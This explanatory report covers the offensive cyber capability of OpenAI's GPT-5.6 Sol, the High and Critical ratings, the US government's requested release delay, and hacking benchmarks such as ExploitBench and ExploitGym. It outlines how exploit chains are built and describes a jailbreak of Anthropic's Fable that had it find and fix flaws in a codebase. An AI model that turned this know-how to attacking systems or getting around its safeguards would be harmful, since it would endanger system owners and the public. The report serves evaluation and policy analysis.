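# The hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and the US government's request to delay its release

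## What GPT-5.6 Sol is and how OpenAI rates hacking ability

GPT-5.6 Sol is a large language model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. It is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models; Terra is a cheaper middle model, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI opened a preview of all three on 26 June 2026, but only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked for a delay. It released them to the public on 9 July.

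The government was worried about Sol's ability to break into computer systems. OpenAI, outside testers and security analysts have all produced evidence on that ability, but most of it is hard to follow without knowing how an attack works and what OpenAI means by its two danger ratings, High and Critical.

The models' prices also affect the risk. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists prices per million output tokens of $30 for Sol, $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who probes thousands of systems pays for every attempt, so a cheap model with moderate skill can pose as much risk as a more skilled but expensive one.

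### How an attack comes together

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. For example, suppose a delivery firm runs a parcel-tracking program on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. The program reserves memory for a twenty-character tracking number, but its programmer forgot to make it check for longer input.

An attacker who suspects the flaw sends two thousand characters. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites data the program needs, so it crashes. A crash shows that something is wrong and may take the service offline for a while, but it gives the attacker no control, and many crashes never lead any further. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on tests and safeguards released with the public launch, states that the company counts a crash only as a lead in its most open-ended hacking test.

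The attacker then patiently varies the surplus characters, watches what breaks, and learns that a few of them overwrite a number the program uses as the address in memory where it will write next. The attacker can now write a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. Security researchers call this kind of ability an exploit primitive, and OpenAI describes primitives as "the building blocks of an exploit". An exploit is the code or input that turns the vulnerability into an effect the attacker wants.

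An attacker usually needs more than one primitive. Modern operating systems randomize the layout of memory when a program starts, so the ability to write anywhere is of little use to someone who does not know where anything is. The attacker also needs a way to read memory, such as a bug that makes the tracking page send back a few stray bytes that reveal the layout. With both abilities, the attacker can make the program run the attacker's own instructions. If the firm keeps the program in a sandbox, a walled-off compartment with few rights on the machine, the attacker still has to break out of it, usually through another vulnerability. A full-chain exploit is a working attack that joins all these steps, from first contact to control of the target.

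Much of the evidence about Sol is about how far the model gets along this path. ExploitBench, a benchmark that uses known flaws in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), measures progress in 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code, through a crash and several grades of primitive, to running arbitrary code.

An attacker usually takes over one server in order to reach something else. The delivery firm's machine, for example, holds a file with the password to the backup system. The backup system holds an administrator's login, which opens the payroll database. Moving from machine to machine like this is called lateral movement, and it often requires no new vulnerability. Testers study it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. OpenAI used one such range to test an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had to reach a machine with a failed print job, read the sensitive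 information in that job, and use it to move to another machine.

How useful the tracking flaw is to an attacker depends on whether the program's maker knows about it. If the maker does not know, the flaw is a zero-day, and no fix exists. Once the maker knows, and has usually issued a patch, it is an N-day. N-days remain dangerous on systems without the patch, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code. ExploitBench gives the model the patch and a short description of the bug, so a good score is evidence of skill with N-days, which is different from the ability to find zero-days.

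The choice of target matters as much. The parcel tracker is easy to attack, while a hardened target, such as a current web browser with its sandboxes and frequent patches, is built and maintained to resist attack. A chain that takes an afternoon against the parcel tracker may take a skilled team months against a browser.

### High and Critical

OpenAI rates its models under a company policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In each field, OpenAI looks for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, by which it means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

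A model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the work of finding and exploiting operationally useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's concern is that today's kinds of attack could become numerous enough to upset the current balance between attackers and defenders.

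A model is rated Critical if it can do either of two harder things. The first is to build working exploits for zero-days "of all severity levels", with no human help, across many critical systems that are hardened and in real use. The second is to devise and carry out a novel end-to-end attack against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI fears that a single actor could use such a model to cause a catastrophe, for instance by breaking into military or industrial systems.

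Suppose instead that the delivery firm had decent defences. A model that could break into it and ten thousand similar firms within a week would be rated High, even if it used only well-known techniques. To be rated Critical for its use of zero-days (previously unknown flaws), it would have to use them to break into current browsers, operating systems and industrial controllers, without an expert to pick out the promising leads.

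OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are. A good deal of money therefore depends on which level a model is assigned, and OpenAI makes that decision. The company writes the definitions and runs many of the tests, and its leadership and an internal Safety Advisory Group review the results. The definitions also leave room for judgment, because they put no number on "many" and include no measure for distinguishing a hardened target from a reasonably hardened one.

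OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High in cybersecurity, below Critical. It treated all three as High in the preview system card of 26 June and kept that rating in July. It excluded Critical mainly because Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in any standard configuration when OpenAI set it to attack widely used and hardened software. OpenAI reasoned that this finding also covers Terra and Luna, which are weaker.

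### Earlier High ratings

People sometimes take Sol for OpenAI's first High-rated model in cybersecurity. It was not: OpenAI had been releasing models under that rating since February.

| Model | Date | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | High |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 23 April 2026 | High |
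| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 26 June 2026 | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Critical |

In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's models had improved from 27% in August to 76% in November on a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text. The company still placed GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, below High, but it expected models to cross the threshold soon.

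OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company had looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required the same three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden. It matched a benchmark to each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all the thresholds.

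GPT-5.3-Codex improved on GPT-5.2-Codex mainly on the cyber range, where OpenAI reports that the pass rate rose from 53% to 80%. Its score on a benchmark of attacks on web applications rose only from 87% to 90%, and it did no better on professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. OpenAI considers success on all of these benchmarks necessary for a High rating but not enough to prove one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'", Fortune (2026) reported. *Model Evaluation*, by the security lab Irregular, more cautiously called High "a conservative deployment posture". GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's test of long operations.

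By April OpenAI had firmer evidence. It reported that GPT-5.5 had kept up vulnerability research on real, hardened software for days at a time, and took this as important evidence that the model had High capability. It drew the same conclusion about Sol. The High rating therefore covers a wide range, from a model whose High capability OpenAI could not rule out to one that builds exploit primitives against browsers. The rating doesn't show how much stronger Sol was than the models already on sale that spring, and if it were enough to justify a delay, it would have justified one in February.

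In March, OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 mini, the small version of GPT-5.4, below High, although its scores were close to the full model's. Mini scored 81% on capture-the-flag puzzles, against 88% for GPT-5.4, and 83% on web applications, against 86%. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended the High rating to both of the smaller, cheaper models. Even Luna beat GPT-5.4 on the company's newer and harder set of puzzles.

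OpenAI had already rated a lighter model High seven weeks before Luna and Terra: GPT-5.5 Instant, which it built for quick answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company based that rating on tests at a much higher reasoning effort (the amount of thinking a model does before it answers) than users would get, and the model remained well behind GPT-5.5 Thinking on long tasks. The June launch was new because OpenAI released a family of models at three prices and rated every one of them High from the first day, including the cheapest.

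OpenAI kept the rating for the revised versions of Sol and Luna that it released in August. By then it was developing a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra and confirmed that it had assessed Sol at High. Four weeks later it released Astra as its first Critical model, with stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover zero-days in a wide range of hardened systems and develop new ways to attack them without anyone directing it along the way.

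### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

Most of the abilities these ratings measure are also useful to defenders. Suppose the delivery firm hires an engineer to test its security. She looks for the missing length check, sends the two thousand characters and watches the program crash. Then she tries to build a primitive, because a flaw that gives an attacker control needs fixing sooner than one that only crashes the program, which can perhaps wait for next month's update. She may also move through the network looking for exposed passwords. An attacker would type much the same commands, up to the point where she writes a patch and the attacker copies the payroll.

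Such work is usually called dual use. In its rules for GPT-5.4, OpenAI classed complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and automated vulnerability research as high-risk dual use, and classed only acts such as stealing data or chaining exploits on other people's systems as harmful actions. The distinction often depends on whether the owner has given permission, which a model cannot determine from the code. OpenAI partly addresses this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which places fewer restrictions on security work for defenders who prove their identity.

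Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model depends on which steps of the path it does well. Defenders can benefit from the early steps alone, since once somebody has noticed the missing length check, adding it may take a single line of code, while an attacker who wants control needs a working chain. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 models are better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. It argues that broad access therefore gives defenders an opportunity, which may narrow as offensive skills improve.

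The argument is reasonable, though it comes from the company that sells the access, and it depends on fixes reaching the machines that need them. It also leaves out attackers who are already good at the later steps. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers what a model can do without human help, so it doesn't cover an expert who takes an exploit primitive from Sol and finishes the chain by hand. OpenAI conceded in June that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

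## Why Washington asked for a delay: official statements and press reports

OpenAI had already released four models with a High rating when the US government asked it to delay GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

Officials have said little in public about what made GPT-5.6 different. On 26 June, the day the restricted preview opened, the White House said only that it was still working with leading AI companies on the challenges of scaling the technology, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Most of the known reasons come from unnamed sources, and they go back to an earlier model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

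### Mythos and the executive order

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. It warned that hackers could use the model's skill at finding software flaws to attack critical computer networks, and gave access only to selected partners. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington. Sacks conceded there was "some truth" in the warning.

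In late April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, met twice with technology companies and trade groups about such models, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive.

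Officials then argued for weeks over how strict a testing programme should be. An early draft of an executive order reportedly allowed 90 days for government review. In May, Trump pulled a draft hours before the signing ceremony because of concerns that it would slow American firms competing with China, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

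The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before the model's public release, but the order places them before the release to partners and sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that.

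All of this is voluntary on paper. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to a second article in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the courts would quickly block an attempt.

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The government asked OpenAI for the delay in June, before the framework existed.

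### The action against Fable 5

Anthropic had just learned that the government could stop a model without any framework. On 9 June it released Mythos 5, along with Fable 5, which it had pitched as a safer version of Mythos. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not enforce the ban user by user in real time, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*, so it disabled the models for everyone.

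Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that findings from Amazon had alarmed people in the White House, who feared that users could bypass the protections against cyberattacks and other harms.

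Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Techopedia adds that Fable also demonstrated exploit code once. Fable returned on 1 July with a retrained filter. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), verified that the filter stopped the technique in more than 99% of attempts.

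After this, a request from Washington was hard to treat as optional. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, calls the Fable action an implicit threat to all future frontier models. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

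### From the request to the launch

The request became public through a leak on 25 June, when The Information reported what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a question-and-answer session the day before and in a memo that day. Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*, which summarises the same report, adds that OpenAI had spent the past month previewing the model to government agencies. Axios had its own unnamed source for the request, and OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. The evidence about the end of the delay is thinner and comes mainly from one unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

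| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to June | OpenAI previews the model to government agencies | Unnamed source in The Information; OpenAI later confirms a preview on the record |
| 24 June | Altman tells staff that only a small group of partners will get GPT-5.6 at first, because the government asked | Two unnamed people in The Information |
| 24 June | Altman discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Axios and the Associated Press, without a named source |
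| 25 June | Altman writes that the government will approve customers one by one, and hopes for a general release a "couple of weeks later" | Leaked memo |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens the preview and states that the government requested the limit | On the record |
| 26 June | About 20 customers have access | Press reports; OpenAI names none of them |
| By 7 July | CAISI carries out further tests | Unnamed source in Axios |
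| 7 July | The administration gives a "green light" | Unnamed source in Axios; a White House official disputes it |
| 7 July, late evening | OpenAI announces a public launch for 9 July | On the record |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases the models to the public | On the record |

None of these reports gives the date of the request, but it must have reached OpenAI by 24 June. Axios' source said it came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office. Babu, summarizing The Information's report for Reuters, names the same two.

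Lutnick's role is less clear. A source told Axios that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. This suggests he was concerned with the conditions for release, but it does not show that the delay was his idea.

The first partners used the models through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and through its API, which lets other software call a model. OpenAI expected to add more customers the following week. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reported that OpenAI was already expanding the preview internationally when it announced the public launch.

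OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions during CAISI's tests, according to Axios' source. In a CNBC interview on 9 July, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not list them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

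### The reasons officials gave

Only two of the reported reasons are about GPT-5.6 itself, and both come from an unnamed source in Axios' report of 25 June. The source said that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that powerful. The source denied that the administration was suddenly becoming more heavy-handed, saying, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber."

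OpenAI's announcement gives the comparison some support. On one benchmark of known browser flaws, it described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had shown to partners in April. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, added that Sol appeared to lag slightly behind the newer Mythos 5. Officials therefore seem to have judged Sol against Anthropic's model, which would explain why they let the earlier High-rated models through. But "Mythos-like" is too loose a standard for a developer to work out in advance whether its next model would be held back.

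The more specific fears are about advanced models in general. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that officials were worried about models finding vulnerabilities in code that foreign militaries or intelligence services, including Russia's and China's, could exploit. Axios adds cybercriminals and rogue insiders to the list and says corporate leaders share security officials' worry.

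According to TechSpot, the administration also believed that a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could get the technology. TechSpot's version deserves less weight than the others because it retells The Information's report and misdates Altman's message to staff. But the idea fits the executive order, which describes early access for trusted partners as a way to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

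If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, a head start gives defenders a chance to report and patch them before attackers can use the model. How much this helped in June depends on who the 20 or so customers were and what they looked for, and neither OpenAI nor the government has named them. Thirteen days is also a short time to find flaws, write patches and get them installed.

None of the reported remarks mentions any specific attack Sol could carry out or system it had broken into. As far as the public record shows, the government acted on a general judgment of the model's strength and on fears Mythos had already raised.

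### Who approved the partners and who cleared the launch

OpenAI's public announcement and a memo from its chief executive, Sam Altman, describe the choice of partners differently. The announcement calls them a group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI picked them and only passed on the names. In the memo, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Constantin (2026) also wrote in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the government had approved each name individually.

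Roytburg and Nolan give the most detail. Citing OpenAI, they report that the company shared customer names and the government gave feedback. The two versions are compatible if OpenAI proposed customers and dropped any that officials objected to, but then the government had a veto, which "shared with" understates. The memo is probably more reliable, since Altman was explaining to his own staff how the preview would work. None of these accounts mentions a customer the government rejected.

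Reports also differ on who ended the delay, but much of the disagreement comes from retellings of Axios's reporting. Holmberg writes that the White House cleared the launch, and Politis writes that the Commerce Department did. Both cite Axios, which credited only "the Trump administration" and mentioned the Commerce Department as the department the testers belong to.

A more serious disagreement is over whether the US government cleared the launch. According to Smillie, OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the executive order and called any tests and meetings voluntary.

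The official is right about the text of the order. The statement is harder to accept as a description of events, because OpenAI had wanted to launch to everyone in June. In a 26 June post on X, which the Center for American Progress quotes, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an "open access launch". OpenAI changed its plan because the government asked, and it launched once it believed the government was satisfied. Whether to call that permission is partly a legal question, and the administration had a reason to avoid the word because its own order disclaims any power to require approval.

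### Whether the delay was justified

OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it in the same announcement. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI said it had accepted the limit as the best route to a wide release within weeks. By 9 July, Altman was more positive about government testing, saying it was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

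In its announcement, OpenAI also gave the limits of its benchmark thresholds as one reason for "stronger safeguards and a phased release". That explanation does not fit easily with Altman's post on X. If the company had been planning to open the model to everyone that day, the phased release was largely the government's idea, and OpenAI was now presenting it as its own precaution.

Many critics objected to the lack of rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules", Roytburg and Nolan reported. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), claimed that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to release a model as strong as Mythos. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another.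 In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner went further and imagined an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model while refusing it to the other.

Conner still thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic took a similar position while protesting against the Fable directive, and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. These objections to the procedure would apply even if Sol had been dangerous enough to justify a much longer delay, and they do little to show whether it was.

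Some security experts disputed the danger of Fable. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. The Associated Press included his comment in its story about the OpenAI preview, so readers can easily mistake it for a judgment of GPT-5.6.

Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found that any risks it showed were also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. His argument concerned a specific finding about a model already on sale. Officials were apparently worried about the overall strength of GPT-5.6, which the public had never used, and Anthropic's two comparable models were offline when the preview began. His argument became somewhat stronger on 1 July, when Fable returned and the public could again use a model that Anthropic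 had derived from Mythos.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had criticized the Fable action as "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". The request to OpenAI came before GPT-5.6's public release, so it was not post-hoc. That timing is an important part of the case for a short review, because a check before launch disrupts far fewer people than a recall. Anthropic said the Fable directive withdrew a commercial product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. GPT-5.6 had no public users when the government made its request.

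A review also lets someone other than the company judge the model. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting AI models before release "just like an FDA drug". A Just Security article recounting this called the order's government benchmark a "sturdy foundation" for such reviews, though its author wanted them to be mandatory.

On this evidence, a 13-day delay was a defensible precaution. It did fairly little harm to OpenAI and its customers, and the government had some reason to think that Sol was close to a model that already worried officials. The way officials handled the delay is much harder to defend. They applied a standard that no company could read, under a framework that did not yet exist, and it is hard to know whether their tests found anything that needed fixing.

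### The government's unpublished tests

CAISI does not appear to have published its tests of Sol, and no intelligence agency appears to have released any of its own. CAISI used to publish such work, and as recently as 1 May it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

Before the request to OpenAI, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the executive order into effect, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which retells the Journal's story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. His office was one of the two that then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so it had helped stop the publication of the kind of evidence that might have shown whether the delay was necessary.

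Members of Congress from both parties objected. On the day the preview opened, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help other researchers and companies (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department, asking it to justify the block on CAISI's reports and questioning the removal of two of the unit's leaders. He set a deadline of 1 September for answers (Khanna, 2026).

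The White House finalized its voluntary framework for later models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) still asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

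The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But around the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

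## OpenAI's own tests of what Sol can attack

The government published nothing about its tests of Sol, but OpenAI described six of its own in the system card of 9 July. The easiest are hacking puzzles on a single machine, and the hardest is a days-long search through the code of real browsers. OpenAI reports a percentage for every test except VulnLMP, which is the main basis for its finding that Sol is below Critical.

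OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, so the scores show what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. The system card shows most scores only in charts, but OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives them as numbers.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% |
| CVE-Bench | Chart only | Chart only | Chart only | Chart only |
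| SEC-bench Pro | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym | 24.9% in two hours, 33.7% in six | 23.2% (time limit not stated) | 12.4% (time limit not stated) | 15.1% in two hours |
| VulnLMP | No score | Not reported | Not reported | No score |

### Puzzles and web applications

OpenAI uses Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench to judge whether a model reaches High. In Capture the Flag, the model gets 63 puzzles and a Linux machine with common hacking tools. A puzzle may require it to break into a vulnerable web server, take a program apart to find its weakness, or defeat a badly designed cipher. The model solves a puzzle by recovering the hidden text.

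OpenAI picked these 63 puzzles because GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest hacking model in February, rarely solved them even with a lot of computing power. The company's older set had already become too easy for models. By the summer, Sol scored 96.7% on the new set, about two puzzles short of a perfect score.

The test therefore no longer separates strong models. Sol leads GPT-5.5 by less than nine points, or about five puzzles, and even a much better model could solve only two more than Sol. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described the same problem with the first benchmarks people used to compare GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Both models scored close to the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. This test's puzzles are also public, so a model may have read solutions during training, and somebody deliberately built a way into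 each one.

CVE-Bench is closer to everyday hacking. It contains real flaws in web applications such as online shops, content-management systems and monitoring tools. The model gets a general description of its task but no source code, and has to probe the running application from outside. OpenAI calls this the "zero-day" configuration, which is a little misleading because the flaws are publicly known and the model just isn't given their descriptions.

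To succeed, the model must find and exploit the flaw. OpenAI measures how often a single attempt succeeds, using three attempts per task, because an attacker who fails often spends more and is easier to detect. It ran only 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the others onto its own systems. The company reports only that the GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier ones, and gives no numbers in the text.

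There was little room to do more than that, because GPT-5.3-Codex had already scored 90% in February. OpenAI's own experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes attacking a web application as essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the database or doesn't. A high score is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to attack browsers, but better evidence for the High rating, which covers simple attacks in large numbers.

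None of OpenAI's six tests for High on GPT-5.6 measures lateral movement, which means moving from machine to machine. In February, OpenAI also relied on a cyber range that required this skill, but for GPT-5.6 the evidence on it comes from outside evaluators.

### Finding a flaw in a JavaScript engine

SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find a flaw in a large, heavily examined program. OpenAI used the May 2026 version, which contains 183 flaws from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. The model receives an old copy of the source code that still contains the flaw, a list of the relevant files, a working engine that reports memory errors, and the broad category of flaw to look for. It doesn't get a patch or crash report.

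The model must then write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs this input on the old engine, on a copy with only that flaw repaired, and on the latest version. If the old engine fails in the expected way and the repaired copy does not, the input has probably triggered the right flaw. An AI judge makes the final classification.

Sol succeeded on 71.2% of the tasks, against 45.8% for GPT-5.5. Its "ultra" mode, in which several copies of the model work in parallel, reached 74.3%. Luna also beat GPT-5.5 here, with 48.9%, although it did worse on both tests that require building an exploit. This fits OpenAI's view that the new models are better at finding flaws than at using them.

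The main weakness is that the test ends when the engine fails, so it doesn't measure whether the flaw gives an attacker any control. The list of files also removes much of the search, which may be most of the work in a real engine. Even so, the task is close enough to real research to produce useful findings. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that its test runs turned up three vulnerabilities and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google.

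### From a known flaw to an exploit

ExploitBench begins where SEC-bench Pro stops. For each of the benchmark's 41 known V8 flaws, the model gets the patch, a short description, the vulnerable source code, and working copies of the engine with and without the fix. It doesn't get an input that triggers the flaw, though the patch is a strong hint.

The 16 graded steps form five tiers. The first has two steps for reaching the flawed code, and the second has three for triggering the flaw. The third has four steps for primitives that work inside V8's sandbox, the walled-off memory that holds a web page's objects. The fourth has five steps that take the attacker outside the sandbox, three for learning where different regions of memory lie and two for reading and writing anywhere in the process. The fifth has two steps for redirecting the program and running the attacker's own code.

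The grader tests whether an exploit works instead of accepting the model's claim that it does. To test a reading primitive, for instance, the grader hides a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. In the original study, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, which the model had leaked or guessed. None earned credit, because the grader changes the addresses every time.

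OpenAI gave Sol five attempts at each flaw and credited every step that any attempt reached. Sol scored 73.5%, close to Mythos Preview's 74.2% and below the 78% of Anthropic's later Mythos 5. Because the score combines steps from all five attempts, it is a poor guide to how often a single attempt would work. The test also runs V8 alone, without the rest of the browser. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks, because a real attacker also has to avoid detection and may not know the target's exact version.

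ExploitGym has a much stricter rule for success. The model must attack a remote copy of a program and retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. It is given the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and an AI judge checks that it used that flaw. OpenAI ran 869 tasks: 502 on flaws in ordinary C or C++ programs, 181 on flaws in V8 and 186 on flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

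Sol solved 24.9% of the tasks with a two-hour limit per run and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. GPT-5.5 solved 15.1% with the two-hour limit, so Sol's rate was about 65% higher, though OpenAI wrote that Sol "almost doubles" it. The announcement's summary table shows a wider gap because it compares Sol's six-hour score with GPT-5.5's two-hour score.

Partial credit makes a large difference to these scores. Suppose a model reached and triggered all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, built the four sandbox primitives and learned the three memory locations, but got no further. It would complete 12 of the 16 steps (2 + 3 + 4 + 3) for each flaw and score 75%, slightly more than Sol. Under ExploitGym's rule, it would score zero because it never ran any code.

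Another model could complete all 16 steps on 18 of the flaws but only nine on each of the other 23. Its ExploitBench score would be (18 × 16 + 23 × 9) ÷ (41 × 16), also about 75%. An attacker would much prefer this model because it produces 18 working exploits. In Lee and Brumley's original tests, Mythos Preview did run code on 18 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI gives no such count for Sol in its text, so Sol's score of 73.5% could include many finished exploits or few.

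On ExploitGym, Sol does finish exploits, but usually against weaker defences. Testers can switch the benchmark's protections on and off, and the baseline has them off, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a report from Anthropic. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, found that success rates fell substantially with standard defences on. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) calls ExploitBench the harder task, partly because more protections stay on. Sol still scores a higher percentage on ExploitBench, purely because that benchmark gives credit for partial progress.

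In another respect, ExploitGym makes models look weaker than they are. The judge gives credit only if the model uses a particular flaw, though a real attacker could use any flaw that lets him in. In the original tests, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on 226 tasks but got credit for only 157, as Cheng and colleagues report.

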